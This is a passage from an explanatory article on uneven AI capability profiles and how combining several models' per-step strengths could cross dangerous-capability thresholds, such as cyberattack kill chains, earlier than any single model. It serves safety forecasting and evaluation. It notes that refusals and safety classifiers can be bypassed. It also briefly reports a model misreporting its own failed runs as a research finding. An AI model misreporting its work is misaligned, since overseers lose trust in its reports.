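# Uneven AI capabilities and the combined best of several models in forecasts of dangerous capability

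## What are a jagged capability profile and a composite frontier?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, have uneven skills. A model may write expert-level software but fail at a puzzle that most adults solve, and the best model at one task can do worse than another model at the next. This unevenness matters when forecasting dangerous capability, the point at which AI would let someone carry out a seriously harmful project such as a major cyberattack. Such a project has many steps, and forecasters can get different dates depending on whether they ask when one model will manage all of them or when a combination of the best models for each step will.

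An invented example shows the difference. A project has four steps, and three models are on the market. Each number below is the percentage of attempts in which a model completes a step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 55 | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Model C | 65 | 60 | 90 | 45 |
| Highest score in the column | 90 | 85 | 90 | 80 |

Model A leads at steps 1 and 4, Model B at step 2 and Model C at step 3. No single model matches the bottom row, because each scores 60 or lower on at least one step and every score in the bottom row is at least 80. A person with access to all three models might still come close to that row by moving the work between them.

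### Capability profiles and the word "jagged"

Each of the first three rows is a *capability profile*, meaning one model's scores across a set of tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term this way in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), and point out that the profile depends on which tasks the tester lists. The tester might list cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs people give to models. For a harmful project, the natural list is the project's own steps, which are most like practical skills.

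A model's capability profile is *jagged* when it has high peaks and low valleys relative to human performance. Morris and colleagues compare models with the typical scores of a whole group of people, because individuals are uneven too. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern counts as smooth. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where skilled human entrants averaged 6.24, but 41% on a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the same puzzles, so a valley can disappear within one model generation. Two tests cover very little of a model's profile, and the team uses them only to illustrate a method that produces a single-number "jaggedness index". They leave the measurement of real models to later research.

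The word "jagged" came from the study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment in which consultants worked with and without GPT-4. The article began as a working paper in September 2023 and came out in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). In the article, the frontier is the boundary between tasks where AI assistance improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

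A footnote in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) attributes a related phrase, "jagged intelligence", to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By the time of the Google DeepMind paper in January 2026, the emphasis had moved from people working with a model to the model's own scores. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives an economist's account, in which performance has "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. A press release for the International AI Safety Report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses the term more broadly, listing cases in which larger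 models do worse than smaller ones, or in which accuracy declines as a model spends more steps on reasoning. For combining models, the relevant sense is unevenness across tasks.

Combining models gains something only if they have their peaks in different places, and comparing them with people does not show whether they do. Suppose that Models B and C had Model A's pattern of scores, ten points lower at every step. All three might look very jagged beside a human being, but the row of highest scores would be the same as Model A's. A profile can therefore also be jagged compared with other models, and this second kind of jaggedness determines how much a person could gain by using several. Morris and colleagues state that models differ in their mix of spikes and deficits, and they want public education about AI to stress this, but they do not measure the differences. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific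 Creativity* treats the differences as an opportunity for researchers to combine the strengths of several models and smooth out the unevenness of each. Someone with a harmful project could also try to combine models in this way.

### Why a chain of steps is demanding

A *threat chain* is the ordered series of steps that must all succeed for a harmful project to succeed. The idea comes from military planning. United States targeting doctrine divides an engagement into six stages (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Around 2011, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted this scheme to computer network break-ins in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They call it a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process."

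Their version has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An intruder must get through the first six to reach its goal in the seventh. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* presents the seven phases as steps an adversary must complete. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adopted the same phase names for testing AI models.

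A *subtask* is one step of a threat chain, or the test that stands in for it. Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, for example, so they score it on an exercise that resembles the step. A high score is only indirect evidence that the model can carry out the real step.

Uneven performers do badly on chains because strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. In a school report, Model A's 90 and 80 would offset its 40, but in a chain the work usually stops at step 2, before the 80 at step 4 can matter. The *bottleneck* is the subtask that most limits the success of the whole chain. It is step 2 for Model A and step 4 for Models B and C. Step 4 is also the weakest step in the row of highest scores, but the score there is 80.

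Rodriguez and colleagues call any stage of an attack that presents the attacker with significant hurdles a bottleneck, because the defender has a better chance of disrupting the attack there. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, advises companies to write out threat scenarios stage by stage and look for the bottlenecks where AI could meaningfully help an attacker.

A model with one deep valley is not necessarily harmless for the project as a whole. Hutchins and colleagues concluded from the structure of the chain that a defender has to stop an intruder at only one phase, but they also stress that persistent attackers try again after a failure. A failed step may therefore end one attempt and leave the campaign running. Someone may also make up for the model's weakness. Morris and colleagues argue that a highly jagged system may depend on people to bridge its gaps, and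 that it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than a smoother one. Their argument concerns a system acting on its own. When a person is misusing the system, that person can bridge the gap with their own skill, ordinary software, or a second model that is strong where the first is weak.

### Thresholds written for one model

A *hazard threshold* is the level of capability at which a forecaster, developer or regulator treats serious harm as feasible. Definitions of serious harm vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most large developers' safety policies contain thresholds of some kind, according to the review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the developers compare their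 models' test results with these thresholds.

These thresholds are usually worded in terms of a single model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by tracing the foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities "a model must possess" to cause it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's highest threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level.

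Google considers other companies' models as a point of comparison. If models of similar ability and with few safeguards are already public, the company may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. This comparison doesn't cover what a person could do with Google's model and a competitor's model together.

The invented table shows why the omission could matter. If the forecaster sets the hazard threshold at 75 on every step, Model A falls short at steps 2 and 3, and Models B and C each clear only one step. A developer who tested any one of the three would correctly report that the model was below the threshold, even though the highest score at every step is above it.

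### The question, and why it moves a date

A forecaster has to choose between two quantities. The *best single model* is the one that does best on the whole chain, or on the whole set of tests; in the table, this is most plausibly Model A. The *composite frontier* is the capability on the whole chain if each subtask goes to the model that scores highest on it. "Frontier" here means the best that the available models allow, not the boundary between tasks that Dell'Acqua and colleagues meant. The composite frontier is idealised because it assumes that the person knows which model to pick at each step and that nothing goes wrong when one model takes over another's unfinished work.

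So does danger arrive when one model can do everything, or when the available models can do everything between them?

In the idealised case, the composite date can never be later than the single-model date, because once one model clears the threshold at every step, the highest scores clear it too. The composite date can be earlier if different models are strongest at different steps. Suppose a forecaster expects Model A's developer to need a year to bring steps 2 and 3 up to 75, and expects no rival to get there sooner. A forecast based on single models would date the hazard a year from now, although the combined models already pose it, and any safeguard timed to that forecast would come a year late. But if work often fails when it is passed from one model to another, the composite date is a false alarm, and a government that acted on it would restrict useful systems too early.

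Morris and colleagues describe a related problem for forecasters. Extrapolation would be fairly easy if capabilities advanced evenly, but with jagged models, a forecaster who tracks only general ability can be surprised by a sudden spike. Forecasters can also miss the effect of combining models, because spikes in separate models, none of them alarming by itself, may together cover a whole chain.

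For cyberattacks, part of the question may already be out of date. On 1 December 2026 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that the government's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, goes further and reports that one leading model can independently carry out the full chain against a real network. It also warns against evaluating models "in isolation", meaning without the tools and control software around them, which is a separate matter from combining several models.

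Once one model can complete a chain by itself, forecasters no longer need the composite frontier to determine whether the threshold has been crossed. They can still use it to estimate how much earlier the warning might have come. Whether a combination of models would cross the threshold remains an open question for better-defended targets, for other kinds of harm, such as biological weapons, whose chains have different steps, and for anyone who cannot get the strongest model. A composite frontier consists of the models that a particular person can use, and in August 2026 Astra was available for OpenAI's internal work but not to the public.

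## Why do different models lead on different subtasks?

A second model helps only where its strengths differ from the first one's, but the research that uses the word "jagged" mostly compares models with people. Evidence about differences between models comes mainly from statistical analyses of test scores and from trials that give competing products the same tasks.

### An index of unevenness compared with people

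The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose starts by converting each test score into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average score of a comparison group of people, and σ is the standard deviation of that group's scores, which measures how widely they spread. A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average. The tester then clips scores above 3 to 3 and scores below −3 to −3. Without clipping, one task at which the model is vastly superhuman would outweigh all the others, and a task that no person can do might produce an infinite value. Morris and colleagues concede that such a ceiling is somewhat arbitrary.

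The index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the N tasks in the profile, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model scores 0 if it is equally far from the human average on every task, whether above or below it. With clipping at 3, J cannot exceed 3.

In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score gives (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, or roughly the top 3% of the skilled entrants. Its visual puzzle score gives (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02, or about the bottom 16% of people.

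| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both but much more on the puzzles, so the gap narrowed and J fell by about 0.6.

This does not show that Gemini became smoother in general. If a tester added a third task on which Gemini 3 Pro scored −3, the lowest score the clipping allows, its J would rise from 0.91 to 2.19, well above its predecessor's J on the original two tasks. The comparison groups also differ, since only the mathematics baseline comes from skilled competitors.

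More tasks would fix some of this, but even a perfect J would not measure how much someone could gain by combining models. A model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores swapped would be poor at mathematics and excellent at puzzles. Its J would also be 1.50, and together the two models would reach 1.99 on both tasks. An exact copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the same J too, but combining it with the original would add nothing.

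### The general factor and what it leaves over

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a *general factor*, a single overall level of ability that accounts for part of every score. Language models show the same pattern. In its simplest form:

score of model i on task j = aⱼ + bⱼ × gᵢ + rᵢⱼ

The model's overall level is g. The task has an easiness, a, and a weight, b, for how strongly it rewards overall ability. The *residual*, r, is how far the model lies above or below what its overall level predicts for that task. If all residuals were zero, the model with the highest g would lead on every task, and the composite frontier would match the best single model. A model with a lower g leads on a task only if its advantage in residuals outweighs its rival's advantage in overall level. Specialists therefore matter most when the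 leading models have similar overall levels.

The research group Epoch AI has the largest public collection of scores for testing this picture. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to the scores behind an earlier version of the index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, that accounts for the most variance between models, then a second that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and similar in size, as expected of a general factor.

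The second component is only borderline significant. It separates agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, from vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it all came from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI, a pattern the analyst recognised only after a colleague identified it as "Claude". The remaining components are about as large as random data would produce.

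Some of the other half of the variance is noise rather than specialisation, and Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from similar models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise, so some apparent leads are accidents of testing. But principal component analysis detects patterns that several benchmarks share, so it can't distinguish one model's real peak on one task from noise, and a single peak may be all that a combination needs. Older studies disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one.

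Correlations between benchmarks also overstate the general factor for models of the same age. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. (Its method note swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake.) But some of the benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a narrow range of release dates might rank some models differently. That warning applies to someone choosing between the current leading models for a project, since those models were released close together.

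Among the leading models of autumn 2026, residuals changed the order on software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. If the sub-scores share the overall scale, Astra should have led on software engineering by about 2 points but trailed by 3, so the two models' residuals differ by about 5 points. That is more than the 4-point overall gap between Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

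### Training, data and developers' choices

A common explanation for jaggedness is training on tasks with checkable answers. A developer has a model attempt a problem many times, uses a program to check each answer, and reinforces the attempts that pass. This works well for mathematics and code but badly for tasks that require taste. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness by pushing a model towards specific goals, though they do not test the idea.

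The models' results on real work fit the explanation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from Epoch AI's operations. They found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of the house style. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model succeeded on 15.8% of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. A project counted as a success only if human judges found the work as good as a professional's.

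Training on tasks with checkable answers explains why models' abilities differ from people's better than it explains why models differ from each other. If all developers trained on the same checkable tasks, their models would be weak at the same things. Models diverge when developers focus on different tasks and the resulting gains don't carry over to other tasks.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a theoretical account of when training produces uneven abilities. They treat training as a fixed budget of updates divided among abilities. Giving one ability a larger share reduces the guaranteed improvement in the others, unless the abilities overlap. Each pair of abilities has an overlap coefficient, which is positive if training one also helps the other and negative if it harms the other. Profiles should be most jagged when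 a developer concentrates its effort and the overlaps are weak. Shu and Wei prove this under simplifying assumptions and do not measure it in any real model.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* describes small experiments that trained tiny neural networks to predict the next board in a game. Each board had five slots containing numbers, but only the first slot's total affected the prediction. After training, a simple program could read that total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time, so the network had kept little information that its task didn't require. Another experiment started with a component that calculated all five totals exactly, and a single training update on the prediction task made it inexact. Whether large models behave the same way is untested.

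The evidence on data is thinner because outsiders rarely know what commercial models were trained on. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the wrong answers of 37 models on a multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was one of the most unusual, and Bradley suggests this may be because its developers had tuned it on code. One method of grouping the models showed much more diversity among proprietary models than among open ones, which Bradley guesses comes from more varied training data. A second method mostly separated proprietary models from open ones, so the result depends on the method.

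Different models may lead on different subtasks partly because their developers have different priorities. Epoch AI considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI counts Claude models as mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

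Later events support that reading. In Epoch AI's analysis, skill at operating a computer was one of the traits that distinguished Claude models. In 2026 OpenAI made computer use a selling point of *GPT-6 Astra*, reporting a score of 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* calls this Astra's clearest technical win. These are OpenAI's own figures on a newer version of the test. Still, a rival that decided to invest in one of Claude's strengths caught up with it, while the older split between mathematics and software engineering remained in Lee's figures.

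### Tools, thinking time and refusals

Some differences between models arise after training. A model usually works inside *scaffolding* (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. Morris and colleagues restrict their index to the model itself and note that tools such as calculators and search engines could change a profile substantially. For example, weak arithmetic hardly matters if a model can run a calculator. When the best score on the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, the testers had upgraded both the models and the scaffolding, so the gain came partly from each. A lead on a leaderboard may likewise come from the scaffolding, in which case a user could get the same benefit by moving a rival model into better scaffolding.

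Which model leads can also depend on how long the models are allowed to reason. Models reason by producing text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and a user or tester can limit the number of tokens. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four openly available models on three sets of mathematics and science questions at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On all three sets, the leading model changed with the limit. On school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B led with 94.9% at 4,096. On graduate-level science, the smallest of the four models led with 21.2% at 512 tokens but not at 1,024.

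Some of these reversals arise only because a tight limit cuts off a verbose model before it answers. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B was cut off on 59.7% of the science questions. On the competition mathematics questions, GPT-OSS 20B led at the highest limit when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four models finished. But even after excluding cut-off answers, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models answered 3–19% of questions correctly at one limit and wrongly at a higher one, depending on the model and the test. For 86–94% of those questions, only one of the four models showed this pattern. These are small models with short limits, so the exact reversals are weak evidence about current leaders, but a ranking made at one token limit may not hold at another.

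Refusals lower a model's measured score without lowering its ability. A developer may train a model to decline dangerous requests, or put a separate filter, called a safety classifier, in front of it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields and found that classifiers lowered the overall scores of some of the strongest. They therefore published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, the three fields where classifiers sometimes intervene. In one of those fields, they think the top model probably came first because competing models refuse more often.

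Kan and colleagues argue that either ranking could be called correct. For forecasts of dangerous capability, the choice between them depends on who is using the model. A refusal limits what the model can do for someone who cannot get past it, but not for someone who can, or for a developer's staff working without the filter. The fields with the most refusals are also the closest to the steps of a threat chain, so test scores are least reliable as a measure of underlying ability in the fields where forecasters most need them.

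### Do models fail in the same places?

If models failed on unrelated tasks, a second model would often succeed where the first had failed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

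For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, pairs of models did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with one in three by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

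Kim and colleagues then used regression, a method for separating the effects of several features, to see which pairs of models agreed most. Models from the same company made more similar errors on both leaderboards. So did models with the same architecture on Hugging Face, the only dataset that included architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the predicted agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies was about 60%. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, adding the regression coefficients gives a predicted agreement of about 74%.

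Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This doesn't directly measure whether a second strong model would fill the first one's gaps, because it excludes the questions that only one model gets right, which are where a combination gains. Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy. If they fail on the same fifth of the questions, someone who always knew which model to trust would still score 80%, but that person would score 100% if the models failed on different fifths. The agreement rate on shared failures doesn't show how much the failures overlap. A high rate does suggest that the models learned similar misconceptions, which makes overlapping failures more likely.

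Faulty questions also inflate the figure. In Bradley's study, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 of them agreed on a wrong answer to each of six more. In six of those seven cases, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they should make up a growing share of the remaining "errors" as models improve. Some of the extra agreement between accurate models may therefore reflect only faulty questions.

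Multiple-choice questions are also very different from the long tasks in a threat chain. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* covers office-style work with software tools. It reports that when models from different laboratories fail the same task, they share an error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in persistent blind spots, but its figure is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results.

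### A tie on an index and a gap at work

Models that make the same mistakes can still differ widely in how well they do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round of Epoch AI's tests on its own work. Staff grade each result by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over. None of the six models met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A forecaster who looked only at the ECI would have treated the two models as equally capable.

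The 17-point gap is an average over a few task types at one organisation, graded by its own staff. It shows a residual for this kind of work, but not that each model leads on some of the tasks. If Fable 5.2 led on all of them, combining it with Astra would add nothing here. The gap was also new, since the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% in the October round.

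The order was reversed on a different set of professional tasks, the 11-field test by Kan and colleagues, also from November. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, although Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad at software engineering. Astra led overall despite the filters and its weakness in software engineering, which suggests that it was well ahead in some other fields. The two trials make a stronger case together than either does alone, because they compared the same two models in the same month and had different leaders.

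### Are the profiles converging?

If models are growing more alike, the gap between the composite frontier and the best single model will shrink, and forecasters can eventually ignore the composite. Whether models are converging depends on which of their properties is compared.

Models are probably moving closer to the human pattern, at least at the low end of their abilities. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. This affects what one model can do alone, but we can't tell from it whether two models share the same remaining weaknesses.

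The leaders are also close in overall level, which is a reason to expect more from combining them. When two models are level, even small residuals determine which one leads on each task. A model that is far ahead overall leads nearly everywhere regardless of its residuals, as Fable 5 did on Toloka's tasks, where it was almost eight points ahead of the next model.

For the residuals themselves, the evidence conflicts. Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that better models fail more alike. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found something similar as they raised the token limit: they compared the sets of questions that different models answered correctly, and the average overlap between two models' sets rose from 5% to 74%. But the overlap stayed well short of complete, and on the graduate science questions the four models still had very different sets of correct answers at the highest limit.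 (How much a user gains by choosing among models with such differences is a question for routing studies.)

A weakening general factor would suggest that models' strengths are diverging. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies principal component analysis to 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, and its title indicates that the general factor declined. Krakauer notes that general intelligence, as psychologists use the term, describes how strongly abilities correlate, not how many abilities there are. Models can therefore improve at everything while the correlations between their skills weaken.

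The leading models of late 2026 seem close in overall ability and fail in partly similar ways, but they still differ enough that the lead changes from one subtask to another. The direct comparisons at the frontier (Lee's sub-scores, Epoch AI's work tasks and the 11-field test) deserve more weight here than the error studies, which mostly cover older models and multiple-choice questions. The comparisons do not support a stable division of labour. Claude lost its advantage in computer use to a rival once OpenAI invested in it, and a tie on Epoch AI's work tasks became a 17-point gap in about a month. Developers who can afford to train for everything will probably keep fixing the weaknesses their customers complain about. They have much less commercial reason to fix weaknesses that matter only for a harmful project, and safety training lowers measured scores in those areas.

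## Why can the combination cross a threshold before any single model?

When different models lead on different subtasks, a person who can use all of them can pick the strongest one for each step, which a person with only one model can't do. How much this improves the odds of the whole project depends on how the chances of success at each step combine. The usual rule for combining them comes from an economic theory about human workers.

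### The O-ring rule

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because the launch temperature made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from this example and models a firm whose product requires many tasks, where a mistake in any task can spoil the product. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task. In the simplest case, q is the chance that the worker does the task perfectly, and any mistake makes the product worthless. Expected output is then proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together.

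Applied to a threat chain of K steps, the rule gives:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Here p₁ is the chance of completing step 1, and so on. Because these chances are multiplied, longer chains require a higher success rate at each step. To succeed half the time over four steps, a model needs about 84% at each step, and over ten steps it needs about 93%. In Kremer's example of a bottleneck, halving everyone's skill at two tasks cuts output by 75%, however good the workers are at everything else.

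The rule makes two assumptions that often don't hold for AI models. The first is that mistakes at different tasks are independent, so a failure at one does not make a failure at another more likely. The second is that quantity can't replace quality. In Kremer's model, a restaurant cannot make up for the lack of one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

### Why the composite frontier is never lower

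Write pᵢⱼ for the chance that model i completes step j, and mⱼ for the highest chance that any model has at step j. By definition, no model beats the highest score at any step:

pᵢⱼ ≤ mⱼ for every step j

None of these numbers is negative, so multiplying the K inequalities together keeps their direction:

pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × … × pᵢ_K ≤ m₁ × m₂ × … × m_K

The left side is model i's chance of completing the whole chain, and the right side is the composite frontier. This holds for every model, including the best one.

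If every model has some chance of success at every step, the two sides are equal only when one model leads, or ties for the lead, at every step. If another model does better at even one step, the left side is smaller. The two sides are also equal, at zero, if there is a step no model can do.

In the invented example below, three models are equally good overall but have their strengths in different places.

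| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole chain | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30.2% | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 30.2% | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30.2% | 0.6 |
| Composite frontier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58.3% | 0.8 |

If the hazard threshold is a 50% chance of success, the composite exceeds it but none of the three models does. The composite is nearly twice as likely to succeed as any single model, although the chance of success on a typical step rises only from 0.74 to 0.87. A longer chain increases this relative advantage but lowers every success rate. If the project went through the same four steps twice, each model would succeed 9.1% of the time and the composite 34.0%, almost four times as often but still below the threshold.

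The same arithmetic determines how much a person gains from one more specialist. Suppose someone who uses only Model A raises step 4 from 0.7 to 0.8. Their chance of completing the whole chain rises by 4.3 percentage points. For someone who already has 0.9 at each of the other steps, the same improvement adds 7.3 points. Kremer uses this logic to explain why firms with skilled workers bid the most for other skilled workers.

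The example overstates the composite's advantage because each model is weak exactly where another is strong. It also assumes that nothing is lost in the three handoffs, from A to B to C and back to B.

### Chains limited by their weakest step

Some thresholds depend on the lowest score in the chain, as when a forecaster requires every step to clear the same level. The composite can't do worse than any single model under this rule either. Its score at each step is at least as high as model i's score there, and so at least as high as model i's lowest score. The composite's lowest score is therefore at least as high as model i's. This is the max–min inequality. In the example, the lowest score rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

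A single model can match the composite more easily under this rule, because it only has to reach the composite's lowest score at every step. Suppose Model D scores 0.8 on all four steps. Its weakest step is as good as the composite's, so combining models no longer helps. Under the product rule, Model D would succeed only 41% of the time, and the composite would keep most of its advantage. A forecaster therefore has to decide how the steps combine before judging whether a consistently good model has made the composite irrelevant.

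*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes a similar structure in whole economies. When a producer needs all of its inputs, a problem with any one of them can hold back output. When buyers can easily substitute one product for another, output depends disproportionately on the most productive suppliers. The composite frontier has both features. A project needs every step, but a person can use whichever model is best at each one, so the combination is limited by the step where the best available model is weakest.

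### Turning the gap into time

A higher score today means an earlier date for crossing the threshold. A simple mathematical model that uses levels of ability instead of probabilities gives a rough idea of how much earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with an S-shaped curve, on which an AI model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Since the curve always rises, the AI model with the highest level of ability on a step also has the highest chance of completing it.

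Suppose M models have the same overall level, which rises by g per year. On each of the project's K steps, each model's level differs from the overall level by a residual. The residuals are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The project becomes feasible when performance on every step reaches the same required level.

Let F be the chance that one model falls short of the required level on one step. All M models fall short on that step with probability F^M, so at least one clears it with probability 1 − F^M. For the composite to succeed, this has to happen on all K steps. The level that the composite has an even chance of clearing therefore solves:

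(1 − F^M)^K = 1/2

A single model clears all K steps with probability (1 − F)^K. The chance that none of the M models does so is 1 − (1 − F)^K, raised to the power M. The level that the best single model has an even chance of clearing therefore solves:

(1 − (1 − F)^K)^M = 1/2

With three models and four steps, the first equation gives F = 0.54. On the normal curve this corresponds to a level 0.11s above the models' overall level. The second gives F = 0.33, or 0.45s below it. The gap is 0.56s, and since everything rises at the rate g, the composite reaches any required level earlier by:

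lead time = gap ÷ g

The table gives the gap for several cases, with the lead time under two assumptions about s.

| Models (M) | Steps (K) | Gap | Lead if s is half a year of progress | Lead if s is 2.6 months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.37s | 2.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 3 | 4 | 0.56s | 3.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 10 | 0.55s | 3.3 months | 1.4 months |
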